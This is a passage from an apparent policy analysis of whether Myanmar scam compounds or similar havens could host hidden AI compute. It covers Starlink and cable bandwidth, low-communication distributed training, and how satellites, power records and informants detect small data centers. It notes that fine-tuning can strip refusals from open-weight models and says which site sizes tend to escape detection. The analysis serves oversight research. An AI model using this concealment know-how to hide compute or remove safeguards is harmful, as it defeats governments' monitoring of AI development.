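Memory is again the tighter limit. Adjusting every parameter of a trillion-parameter model requires storing several extra numbers for each one, about 12 terabytes in total, which would fill the memory of 150 H100s. Most people who fine-tune large models instead keep the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional parameters. That needs little more memory than running the model, so one B200 server might be enough.

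Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's precautions. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. Researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove most such refusals, and a developer can't stop someone who has the weights from doing it.

Making a model substantially better at difficult tasks takes more computing. Developers now do much of this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. Mistral raised Large 4's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41% with three weeks of this training, but did not say how many chips it used. The model has to write out every attempt, and a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would keep Lambda's server busy for 82 days, or 100 H100-equivalents for 15 days, not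 counting the training itself. The operator would also need a large supply of tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and people who know how to design them.

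## What satellite and cross-border links can carry

A haven would need a link to send out answers if it ran a model for customers elsewhere, or to bring in data if it trained one. A link's capacity is the number of bits it can carry each second, with eight bits to a byte. A good home connection carries about 100 megabits a second (Mbit/s), and 1,000 Mbit/s is one gigabit a second (Gbit/s). Some AI jobs need millions of times as much capacity as others, so the same link may be useless for one job and more than enough for another.

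### How much data each job moves

The heaviest traffic in a large training cluster stays inside the building. Each H100 normally has its own 400 Gbit/s network connection, and the links between chips in the same server are faster. Delay matters as much as capacity because the chips work in step. Messages cross a cluster in microseconds, while a satellite link takes tens of milliseconds. No outside link could replace this network, although low-communication training would need to move far less data.

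Text needs little bandwidth by comparison. A token takes up about five bytes, so a thousand tokens a second needs only 40 kbit/s. At the rate Lambda measured, the 5,600 H100s that Shwe Kokko's old 8 MW connection could have powered would write about 440,000 tokens a second, or 17 Mbit/s. Lambda's test used four tokens of input for each token of output, and at that ratio customers' questions would add about 70 Mbit/s of incoming traffic. Sending every token in its own labelled message could multiply the outgoing traffic by fifty, but an operator can avoid that by sending a sentence at a time.

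Loading a model takes a single large transfer. At 100 Mbit/s, the 525 GB file for a trillion-parameter model would take about twelve hours, and the 1,560 GB file for Kimi K3.1 Pro about a day and a half. Training data is much larger. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 75 terabytes (TB), which would take 69 days to transfer at the same speed. But a cluster reads its data gradually, so the data can arrive during training. The 8 MW hall would need 103 days to repeat GPT-4's training, and an average of 67 Mbit/s would deliver all 75 TB in that time.

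Voice, video and web browsing need more bandwidth than text. A phone call over the internet takes about 0.1 Mbit/s in each direction. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025), which tested satellite and mobile networks, used 5 Mbit/s each way as the requirement for live high-resolution video. An agent browsing the web downloads two or three megabytes per page, mostly images. Opening a page every 20 seconds would take about 1 Mbit/s, nearly all of it incoming.

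Network delay hardly affects text, because a model usually takes longer to start its answer than the answer takes to travel. In a phone call, people start talking over each other once a voice takes more than about 150 milliseconds (ms) to arrive. Agents that browse the web fall somewhere in between. Opening a page can take about five exchanges with the site, so a round trip of 200 ms adds about a second to each page.

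### What the compounds use

Many compounds get online through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX has no licence to offer it in Myanmar, but the dishes are small enough to carry in a backpack. According to The Nation Thailand's *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout* (2025), a charity worker on the Thai side of the border first noticed the dishes in 2023, after an earlier Thai attempt to cut the compounds' connections. The article also reports that the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking group, found 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. The group collected the data from mobile phones and thought it was probably an undercount.

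Photographs also point to heavy use. *The Monthly Roundup*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes satellite images of KK Park taken on 18 February 2025, two weeks after Thailand cut the power, that show more than 1,000 dishes on the roofs. In *Myanmar scam cities booming despite crackdown*, an investigation for the news agency AFP, Kua, Walsh and Lepetit-Chella (2025) counted nearly 80 on one roof there.

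Starlink was also Myanmar's largest internet provider every day from 3 July to 1 October 2025, according to data that Kua and colleagues obtained from APNIC, the regional internet registry. It had first appeared in the ranking in late April, at number 56. At its summer peak, up to 14% of the country's internet users connected through it, Malay Mail (2025) reports. That share is a poor measure of the compounds' use because many other people in Myanmar depend on Starlink, including thousands of residents and resistance fighters in areas where the military has shut down the internet (DVB, *Starlink disruptions hit Myanmar amid crackdown on cyber scam hubs*, 2026).

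A provider can cut off the connection of any site that depends on it. SpaceX disabled more than 2,500 Starlink units near suspected scam centres in late 2025, but Kinetz found two compounds still using Starlink that December.

Compounds also use cables. Tom's Hardware's *Thai cops bust 'audacious' cross-border fiberoptic cable running to Myanmar scam compound* describes a 350-metre cable that Thai officials found in 2026 near Three Pagodas Pass, an area where Karen News had reported new compounds going up in July. The cable served a casino and a suspected scam centre and carried about 6 TB a day, an average of 556 Mbit/s. At that rate, the 525 GB model file would take about two hours to transfer. The cable had 48 fibres, and a single pair can carry 10 Gbit/s with ordinary equipment, so the operators were using a small fraction of its capacity.

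It is hard to tell how traffic divides between satellites and cables. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* reports an investigation by the Associated Press and the TV programme FRONTLINE that analysed more than 200,000 device connections from four compounds. American-registered companies carried about one in five of the signals. If that count includes Starlink, most of the traffic from those compounds probably went out by cable or mobile network.

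### How fast Starlink is

Starlink's speed in nearby countries is the best guide to its speed in Myanmar, because SpaceX doesn't sell the service there. In the last quarter of 2025, Ookla's Speedtest, which users run themselves, recorded median download speeds of 99 Mbit/s in Malaysia, 89 in Bangladesh, 53 in the Philippines and 41 in Indonesia, according to TelecomLead's *Starlink Speed in Asia Pacific*. Speeds in Indonesia had fallen over the year as demand grew.

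A haven would serve its customers over uploads, which are much slower than downloads. In the United States, Starlink's largest market, the 2025 medians were 118 Mbit/s for downloads and 17 for uploads, Telecompetitor reports. Uploads are slightly faster in Somalia. Developing Telecoms' *Starlink beats sub-Saharan African ISPs on download speeds, but not latency* puts it in a group of four countries with median Starlink uploads of 21 to 28 Mbit/s in early 2026, compared with 10 to 18 for their local providers. Starlink also operates in South Sudan, but tech.africa's *Starlink in Africa* (2026) lists Libya among the countries with no launch date.

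Starlink's delay depends mostly on how close the user is to a ground station, where the signal joins the ordinary internet. A round trip took 35 ms in Bangladesh, which has a ground station. It took 39 ms in Kenya and 222 ms in Liberia. The highest figure for any country in the third quarter of 2025 was 282 ms, in the Marshall Islands. RCR Wireless' *Starlink is winning the LEO-based internet race in major markets* (2026) notes that this was still less than half the delay of the fastest traditional satellite service, whose satellites orbit much farther away. All these Starlink figures are low enough for a phone call, though the rest of the route to the other person adds some delay, as does a voice model that has to process speech before replying.

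### The limit on each patch of ground

An operator can add capacity by putting up more dishes only up to a point, because Starlink divides the ground into cells about 20 km across and all the dishes in a cell share the radio spectrum that the satellites can use there. In *The fight over BEAD funding for satellite*, the satellite analyst timfarrar (2025) calculates that Starlink's 2 gigahertz of download spectrum, at three to four bits a second per hertz, gives an American cell about 7 Gbit/s. Regulators count two generations of satellites separately, so the theoretical maximum is about twice that.

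Starlink uploads have a quarter of the spectrum. Broadband Breakfast's *Starlink May Only Meet Federal Standards in Most Rural Areas* reports that X-Lab, a research group at Penn State University, estimated 6 Gbit/s for downloads and only 0.4 Gbit/s for uploads. timfarrar disputes that the upload figure is a hard limit, because X-Lab assumed that one satellite serves a cell at a time, while in practice the system spreads a cell's users over several. He says the main restriction on uploads is how often a dish may transmit. SpaceX originally allowed 10% of the time, to limit people's exposure to radio energy, and has since raised that to 15.5% for ordinary dishes.

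The maximum capacity Starlink could deliver to one cell is probably rising. *Timing Properties of the Starlink Ku-Band Downlink* (2025) gives 16 as the most beams that satellites could point at one cell, while *Toward Pseudorange-Based PNT with Starlink* (2026) gives 128. Both papers are about using Starlink's signals for timing and navigation, and neither measures how much data the extra beams carry. SpaceX also has no obvious reason to aim 128 beams at an area where it has no licence.

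By the older, more cautious numbers, each of the 1,000 dishes on KK Park's roofs would get about 7 Mbit/s down and 0.4 Mbit/s up if all were busy at once. Starlink normally avoids this problem because households are idle most of the time. *Anyone, Anywhere but not Everyone, Everywhere* (Woo, 2025) finds that reaching every poorly served home in the United States would mean selling the same capacity about 35 times over in the densest areas. AI agents working day and night would leave much less unused capacity to share.

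### Which jobs fit

The table covers a typical dish, with 50 Mbit/s down and 15 Mbit/s up, and a hypothetical site with a whole cell to itself, with 7 Gbit/s down and 0.4 Gbit/s up. Text, calls and video depend on the upload speed, and browsing depends on the download speed.

| Job | One dish | A whole cell |
|---|---|---|
| Chips training together in one cluster | Impossible | Impossible |
| Text from eight-H100 servers | 600 servers | 16,000 servers |
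| Phone calls at the same time | 150 | 4,000 |
| Live high-resolution video streams | 3 | 80 |
| Agents browsing the web | 50 | 7,000 |
| Bringing in a 525 GB model | 23 hours | 10 minutes |
| Sending out a 525 GB model | 3 days | 3 hours |
| Bringing in 80 TB of training data | 5 months | 1 day |

Bandwidth would not limit a site's text output, since even X-Lab's low upload figure would carry the plain text from 128,000 H100s, far more than any militia could power. Downloading a model would be slow over one satellite dish but easy over several. A large site could also train a model on data received by satellite, provided all the chips were in one place.

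The 8 MW hall could run nearly 10,000 browsing agents. If each needed 1 Mbit/s, together they would need about 10 Gbit/s, more than the cautious estimate of a cell's capacity. Agents that skipped images or spent most of their time writing would need much less. Live video would reach a limit sooner if many workers used it, because 80 streams would fill a cell's upload capacity. A fraud operation that put synthetic faces on video calls would therefore have good reason to want a cable.

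Text needs little link capacity, which weakens the case for putting chips in a haven at all. A connection that can send out a model's text can also bring in text from a model running elsewhere, and scam compounds already use remote models this way. CNA reports that scammers have used software built mainly on ChatGPT and Gemini to work in dozens of languages. One trafficked worker who used such tools said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift.

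### Carrying the data by hand

Some operators have carried their data on disks instead of sending it over the internet. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center because American rules made such chips hard to get in China. The engineers later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

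The engineers flew because they thought sending the data online could take months. At 100 Mbit/s, the 80 TB would have taken 74 days. If the trip took two days door to door, the suitcases moved the data at an average of 3.7 Gbit/s, not counting the time spent copying it on and off the drives. Some other outlets reported 4.8 petabytes, which is 80 TB per drive rather than in total, but no hard drive on sale at the time held close to that much.

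Moving data on disks is inconvenient for a team that wants to keep changing the data. The company's engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data sets and adjusting the training program before the trip, because they knew large changes would be difficult afterwards. They could also operate openly enough in Malaysia to rent a data center there. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, but that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian rules.

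A delivery to Myawaddy would be shorter. Three of the largest hard drives available could hold all 80 TB, and one portable drive could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kua and colleagues found at least five new ferry crossings on the Moei River that appear to supply the compounds from Thailand. A syndicate that could bring in a 130 kg server could easily bring in the disks.

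## Training one model across many small sites

Disks can carry training data to a site with a poor connection, but they can't easily link sites that are training the same model, because those sites need each other's results throughout the run. Since 2023, researchers have greatly reduced the data these sites must exchange, and several groups have trained models over the internet.

### Why ordinary training needs constant exchange

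The usual way to divide up training is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the next batch of text. The group then calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter that shows how to change that parameter to improve the predictions. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. Each round is called a step, and a large run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

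Chips that train a model together exchange gradients, which are about as large as the model itself. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips in one data center update each other several times a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the start-up Pluralis Research, explains that a single exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes, even for a model with a few billion parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, would take about 5,000 years.

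### Fewer and smaller updates

The best-known way around this is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
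4. The sites average their updates and use the result to adjust the shared starting parameters.
5. Every site loads the adjusted parameters and begins the next round.

If there are M sites, θ is the shared starting point and θₘ is what site m has after its local steps, the averaged update is

Δ = (1/M) × the sum of (θ − θₘ) over all sites.

Subtracting Δ from θ would simply average the copies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later Google paper, notes that the original researchers got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the new one.

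Sites can also compress each update by storing each number with fewer bits, sending only the largest changes, or both. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next update, so the small changes are delayed rather than lost. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send all the changes as 32-bit numbers, a 146-fold reduction.

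For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full update in 16-bit numbers is 200 GB, which takes about four and a half hours to send at 100 Mbit/s. The table shows the sending time for a run of 100,000 steps, less than half the number Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3.

| How a site sends its updates | Number of updates | Time for each | Total sending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step, in full | 100,000 | 4.4 hours | 51 years |
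| After every 100 steps, in full | 1,000 | 4.4 hours | 6 months |
| After every 100 steps, compressed a hundredfold | 1,000 | Under 3 minutes | 44 hours |

The hundredfold compression is slightly optimistic, because the method Lidin and colleagues describe compresses 16-bit numbers by a factor of 73. A site can avoid some of the remaining delay by continuing to train while it sends the model one part at a time.

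Each site also has to receive the others' updates, which can take longer than sending its own. In the Covenant-72B run, every participant downloaded every other participant's update. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, with each participant limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because each compressed update would be about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbit/s would take ten minutes. The timing would make sense if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. In that case, the participants' connections were more like a data center's than a household's.

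Pluralis uses a different method, in which each machine holds only one section of the model. A trainer program passes the text through one machine for each section, and the machines compress their intermediate results about a hundredfold before sending them to each other. A small machine can therefore help train a model too large to fit in its memory.

### What fewer exchanges do to the model

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and their average can be worse than any of them. Rahman describes two copies moving down parallel valleys, where their average position may be on the hill between them.

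Waiting longer between exchanges causes only a small part of the loss. Epoch AI reports that with DiLoCo, each copy of the model trained alone for up to 500 steps with little harm. Rahman puts the loss from infrequent exchange at 2 to 10% of the computing, and from compression at about 1%.

The number of copies matters much more. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same loss occurs each time the number of sites grows eightfold, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a run in one building. Rahman's simulation shows a larger loss, with the useful share of the computing falling from about 60% with seven small sites to about a quarter with a hundred. Both estimates extrapolate from experiments with far fewer copies and much smaller models. Copies of a large model seem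 to drift apart less than copies of a small one, so the real loss may be smaller.

Small sites may also have too little memory for the model the operator wants. The operator can instead train a smaller model on more data, but the extra data helps less and less. In Rahman's example, a run that uses as much computing as GPT-4's training produces a model only as good as one a single cluster could train with a little over a third of that computing.

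Dispersal helps when hardware fails, because sites that train separately can continue without the one that failed. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo also averages updates from whichever sites are ready instead of waiting for all of them. Google simulated a run on 150,000 chips, each failing about once a year, which is close to the worst failure rate in the published training records. The chips did useful work 72% of the time in a conventional run and 99% of the time when divided among 16 groups. Google's actual experiments used only thousands of chips.

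### The largest runs over the internet

The table shows the main training runs by the four groups that have made the most progress. The FLOP figures for Covenant-72B and Consilience are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP | Participants | Quality compared with centrally trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (Templar, 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, each with at least eight B200s | Similar to Llama 2 70B and K2, which has 65 billion |
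| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants, number not established | Worse than Llama 2 7B on all seven tests |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14, with 112 H100s in total | Slightly to clearly worse than Llama 2 7B on all seven tests |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 over the run and about 60 at a time, mostly with consumer cards | Training error close to that of a central run, according to Pluralis |

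The test results for the first three models come from Lidin and colleagues, who trained one of them but ran the same tests on every model. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions with four possible answers, Consilience scored 24%, no better than random guessing. INTELLECT-1 scored 33%, Covenant-72B 67%, and Llama 2 70B 66%. Covenant-72B, which was trained on about half as much text as Llama 2 70B, scored a few points lower on some of the other tests.

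Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence that a model trained over the internet can match a centrally trained one. But Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and both models are far behind the open-weight models that anyone could download in 2026. The run was also small: twenty participants with eight B200s each would need about 320 kW with cooling, less than twice what the 500-worker scam office at Yulong Bay Park probably uses. An operator with that many chips could have put them in one room instead of training over the internet.

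Pluralis-8B shows better than the others what scattered, unreliable machines can do. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, but the training speed mostly held steady. The run was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. It was open to strangers, but someone could have stopped it. Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis ran some of the machines itself, including all those that handled the first and last sections of the model. A central service decided who could join, and Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credentials.

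Not every project described as decentralised trains one model jointly. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes a 10-billion-parameter model produced by a 70-day contest in 2026. Contestants never combined their updates. Each tried to improve the current best version, and a version that beat it took its place, which happened 203 times.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than the first stage of training because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks. Separate copies of the model can do this without contacting each other, even if they are a few updates old. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 collected attempts from more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines making attempts did four times as much computing as those doing the training. If later training accounts for most of the recent progress,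 as thezvi argues, dispersed sites may be more useful than the first-stage runs in the table suggest.

### How far the method can grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. These runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up with frontier training in five and a half years.

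Epoch AI doubts that they will. It thinks much larger runs are technically feasible, because developers have not yet combined all the available ways to save bandwidth, but getting enough chips is a harder problem. To see how many machines a network might attract, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, as much as GPT-4's training. Bitcoin mining is much larger, with equipment worth about $30 billion. That would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could do a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

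From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that the networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their current size, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Evidence from 2026 so far supports its caution. Another year of twentyfold growth would have produced a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, but Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch AI had already reported, and Pluralis-8B is smaller.

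The comparison with volunteers and miners doesn't fit a haven well. Those networks grew because many people already owned computers or bought them hoping to earn coins. A syndicate would have to buy its own chips or persuade strangers to contribute to its model.

The largest AI companies are interested in dispersal for another reason, the difficulty of finding several gigawatts of power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10 GW run across a dozen sites. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Each of the dozen sites would need far more power than any militia has, and the company would have to connect them with dedicated fibre.

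### How many 1 MW sites a frontier run would take

The 700 H100s that one megawatt can power would perform about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at the working rate. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so about 57 one-megawatt sites could match it in a year if spreading the training across them caused no loss of efficiency.

With Epoch AI's rule for the loss from adding copies, the number of sites needed rises to about 150, because each new site makes the others slightly less useful. Rahman's figure for a hundred small sites would put the number above 200, though his sites are much smaller and the cases are not closely comparable. The answer also depends on which model counts as the frontier of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August of that year, took only 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

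| Run to match in one year | FLOP | Sites if nothing is lost | Sites with Epoch AI's loss rule | H100s needed with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 3 | 2,100 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 12 | 8,400 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 57 | 150 | 105,000 |

With B200s, which do more computing for the same power, about 80 sites could match Grok 4. All these figures assume that every site runs all year and that the method works with far more copies than anyone has publicly tried.

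C4ADS studied 21 scam compounds around Myawaddy, which gives an idea of how many sites one haven might have. If each compound set aside 1 MW for AI, together they could do the equivalent of about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, after accounting for the efficiency lost by spreading training across sites. That is more than GPT-5's estimated training compute and about a fifth of Grok 4's. The 14,700 H100s required would cost about $735 million on the grey market. A syndicate that could afford them would still need good data and engineers who could make training across sites work.

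### What dispersal would do for a haven

Dispersal would make power easier to arrange, because an occasional tanker of diesel would supply each site. Starlink would also provide an adequate connection. A typical dish can upload at 15 Mbit/s, so sending a compressed 2 GB update for the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 18 minutes, less than the 20 minutes that Covenant-72B's participants trained between exchanges. Downloading the other 149 updates separately would take more than half a day, so the sites would probably need a better-connected computer elsewhere to average them.

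Splitting a training run across sites would not reduce the total fuel and hardware it needs. Scher and Thiergart point out that a run needing 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centers with 5,000 each, but someone would still have to obtain all 100,000. Training also loses efficiency as copies are added, which increases the hardware needed. A single 57 MW site with 40,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training in a year, while 150 small sites would need 105,000 in total. Those 105,000 chips would equal about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

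The 150 sites would also need far more people. Keeping one technician on duty at each site around the clock would take 600 to 750 employees, not counting guards and generator mechanics. At Llama 3's failure rate, each site would have a fault only about once every three days, so most technicians would have little to do. The operator could instead send repair crews to unstaffed sites, but broken servers would then wait longer for repair.

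Spreading a training run across many sites protects it when they fail separately, but sites in one haven could fail together. Another decision like Thailand's 2025 cut to power and fuel exports, or SpaceX's disabling of Starlink units, could stop most of them at once. In tests on smaller models, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, though it recovered after they removed the failed machines from the group. Even with a method that tolerates missing sites, the run loses their computing power.

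Sites in several countries would be less likely to fail together, and most of the suitable buildings are in places with working governments. In an ordinary town, a 1 MW site could have mains electricity, a good internet connection and local technicians. Pluralis required participants to have at least 200 Mbit/s of download bandwidth, and the median participant had 703. A typical Starlink dish, with about 50 Mbit/s, would not have qualified.

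A haven would become more attractive to some operators if governments started checking small sites elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins, though it warns that a lower threshold would make tracking harder and more intrusive. These rules would also make it harder for those operators to buy chips, since officials who track small clusters would notice more of the chips that go missing.

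## Whether a hidden site would be found, and whether that would stop it

A government that wanted to close an AI site in a haven would first have to find it. The machines fit inside ordinary buildings, so outsiders would look for the large electricity supply and cooling they need. How much outsiders could see depends mostly on the size of the site.

### What a data center looks like from outside

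Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents that gives off about 10 MW of heat from a building of 2,000 square metres. That is 5 kW per square metre, roughly five times what the midday sun delivers. Operators usually remove this much heat with an array of tall cooling towers next to the building. These towers are only economic above about 5 to 10 MW, and buildings that have them are normally much bigger. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

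Satellites can also photograph heat. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one as an advertisement, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The mine is one of the largest in the United States. Each pixel covers about 12 square metres, so a shipping container would fill only two or three. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking a building's temperature over time, because one full of chips that run constantly may stay within a narrow range day and night.

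Construction is visible too. Teague and colleagues concluded that satellite photographs and radar would work best for finding a seabed site while ships were installing or servicing it. The same is probably true on land, where builders have to clear ground and bring in transformers and generators before a large site can run.

Analysts who map data centers from building permits and other public sources mostly study large sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites under 100 MW because nobody has mentioned them publicly. Shwe Kokko's old power connection was under 10 MW, and a militia is unlikely to publish the permits these analysts use.

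### How the signs fade with size

The table compares the cooling plant at each size with the equipment on ordinary American buildings. The last column gives the number of data centers worldwide that draw at least as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten take these counts from a 2023 industry survey by Pilz and Heim. The survey has no figure for 1 MW, so the middle row gives only the range set by the other two rows.

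| H100-equivalents | Visible cooling plant | Ordinary American buildings with similar equipment | Data centers with as much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | An array of cooling towers | 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | 3% of all commercial buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of all commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

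Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites can be dependably detected down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, they expect detection to quickly become much harder.

Their figures for 1,000 H100-equivalents don't fully support so sharp a drop. About 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, which is close to the share of smaller ones that have cooling towers. The buildings with chillers also tend to be large, as they contain 19% of the floor space. Chillers on a small hall might therefore look odd to someone already studying it. But they are low boxes that resemble other rooftop equipment, so a person scanning a whole city would probably overlook them.

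The evidence for the 10,000 figure comes from a program by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. A program that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

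The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. The range is equivalent to about 2,300 to 7,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each, which includes the 5,600 that Shwe Kokko's connection could have powered. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data center, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

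They say that their threshold rests on a single study using public information, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also say they have barely investigated deliberate concealment. They cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

### Electricity records, informants and money

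A utility can search its records for possible data centers because their load stays nearly flat day and night, while most shops and offices use much less power after closing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers have flat loads too, including smelters, paper mills and 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The records can therefore help confirm a suspicion raised by a satellite image, but only if the utility cooperates.

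Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for hidden buildings would find smaller sites. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think this is probably too little to reveal a site. They think the search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Otherwise, they would rather track the chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make all of them.

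People could also reveal a hidden site. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work among their six main ways to check compliance, and treat satellite images as a supplement. They warn that whistleblower programmes and interviews are less likely to work when a few loyal accomplices hold the secret than when a large workforce does. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the people with the skills for frontier AI, whose number they estimate in the hundreds to thousands. They add that secret projects may leave a trail of large payments for chips and other equipment.

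Spreading a training run over many sites gives searchers more chances to find one. Matching Grok 4's training in a year would take about 150 sites of 1 MW. If searchers had only a 2% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one. One discovery might also lead to the others if the same people had supplied or connected all the sites.

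*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, where Rahman works, goes further and concludes that several detection methods together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. That conclusion assumes that governments have agreed to pause AI development and are looking for violators. Nobody is searching havens for AI in that way today.

### The same search in a poor border region

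Myawaddy's electricity records are of little use now that Thailand has cut the supply, but they were informative before. Justice For Myanmar cites a Thai PBS World report in which the head of Thailand's National Security Council said some areas in the border townships were using unusually large amounts of electricity. Justice For Myanmar wants any future contract to give the Thai utility live readings from each line and transformer.

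A 10 MW load would also be much harder to overlook there than in Texas. It would equal about half the electricity Thailand was selling to Myanmar before the February 2025 cut, or a sixth of what the national grid supplied to all of Karen State in 2022. A site that made its own power would need fuel tankers every day or a very large field of solar panels. In a Libyan oil field, it would instead burn gas that was previously flared. Satellites already monitor flares, so a flare that shrank while the oil kept flowing would be a clue, though piping the gas to a power plant would also shrink the flare.

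Searchers would also have far fewer buildings to check than in the United States. Kinetz counts around 30 scam compounds along the border, and Myanmar's officials have spoken of 635 buildings at KK Park alone. If the other compounds had a third as many buildings on average, there would be roughly 6,000. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce about six false alarms there, but thousands in the United States, which has millions of commercial buildings.

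It is harder to tell what is inside a site. A compound already has generators, rows of air conditioners and people working all night, and one with 5,000 workers probably uses more electricity than 1,000 H100s would. From above, a small server hall would look like another air-conditioned block. Even at larger sizes, Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI from other computing, and a cryptocurrency mine needs comparable power and cooling. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much.

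A few methods work better at close range. Aircraft and drones can see finer detail than satellites and view a site from the side. They need permission to fly over a territory, but several of the large compounds are visible from the Thai bank of the river. Koopmanschap and Barten also mention sensors that detect vibration from fans and compressors. These must be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a province.

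Informants may be the best source in Myawaddy, because many people inside the compounds want to leave. Kinetz spoke to workers still trapped in two of them, one of whom said that three of his company's Starlink units had stopped working after SpaceX's ban but a fourth still worked. Someone who notices that could probably also report a locked building with unusually loud fans. More than 7,000 workers left the compounds in the releases of early 2025, and investigators could ask people like them what they had seen. A small server hall in an ordinary town would have only a handful of well-paid technicians, with no reason to talk.

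### What satellites have recorded around Myawaddy

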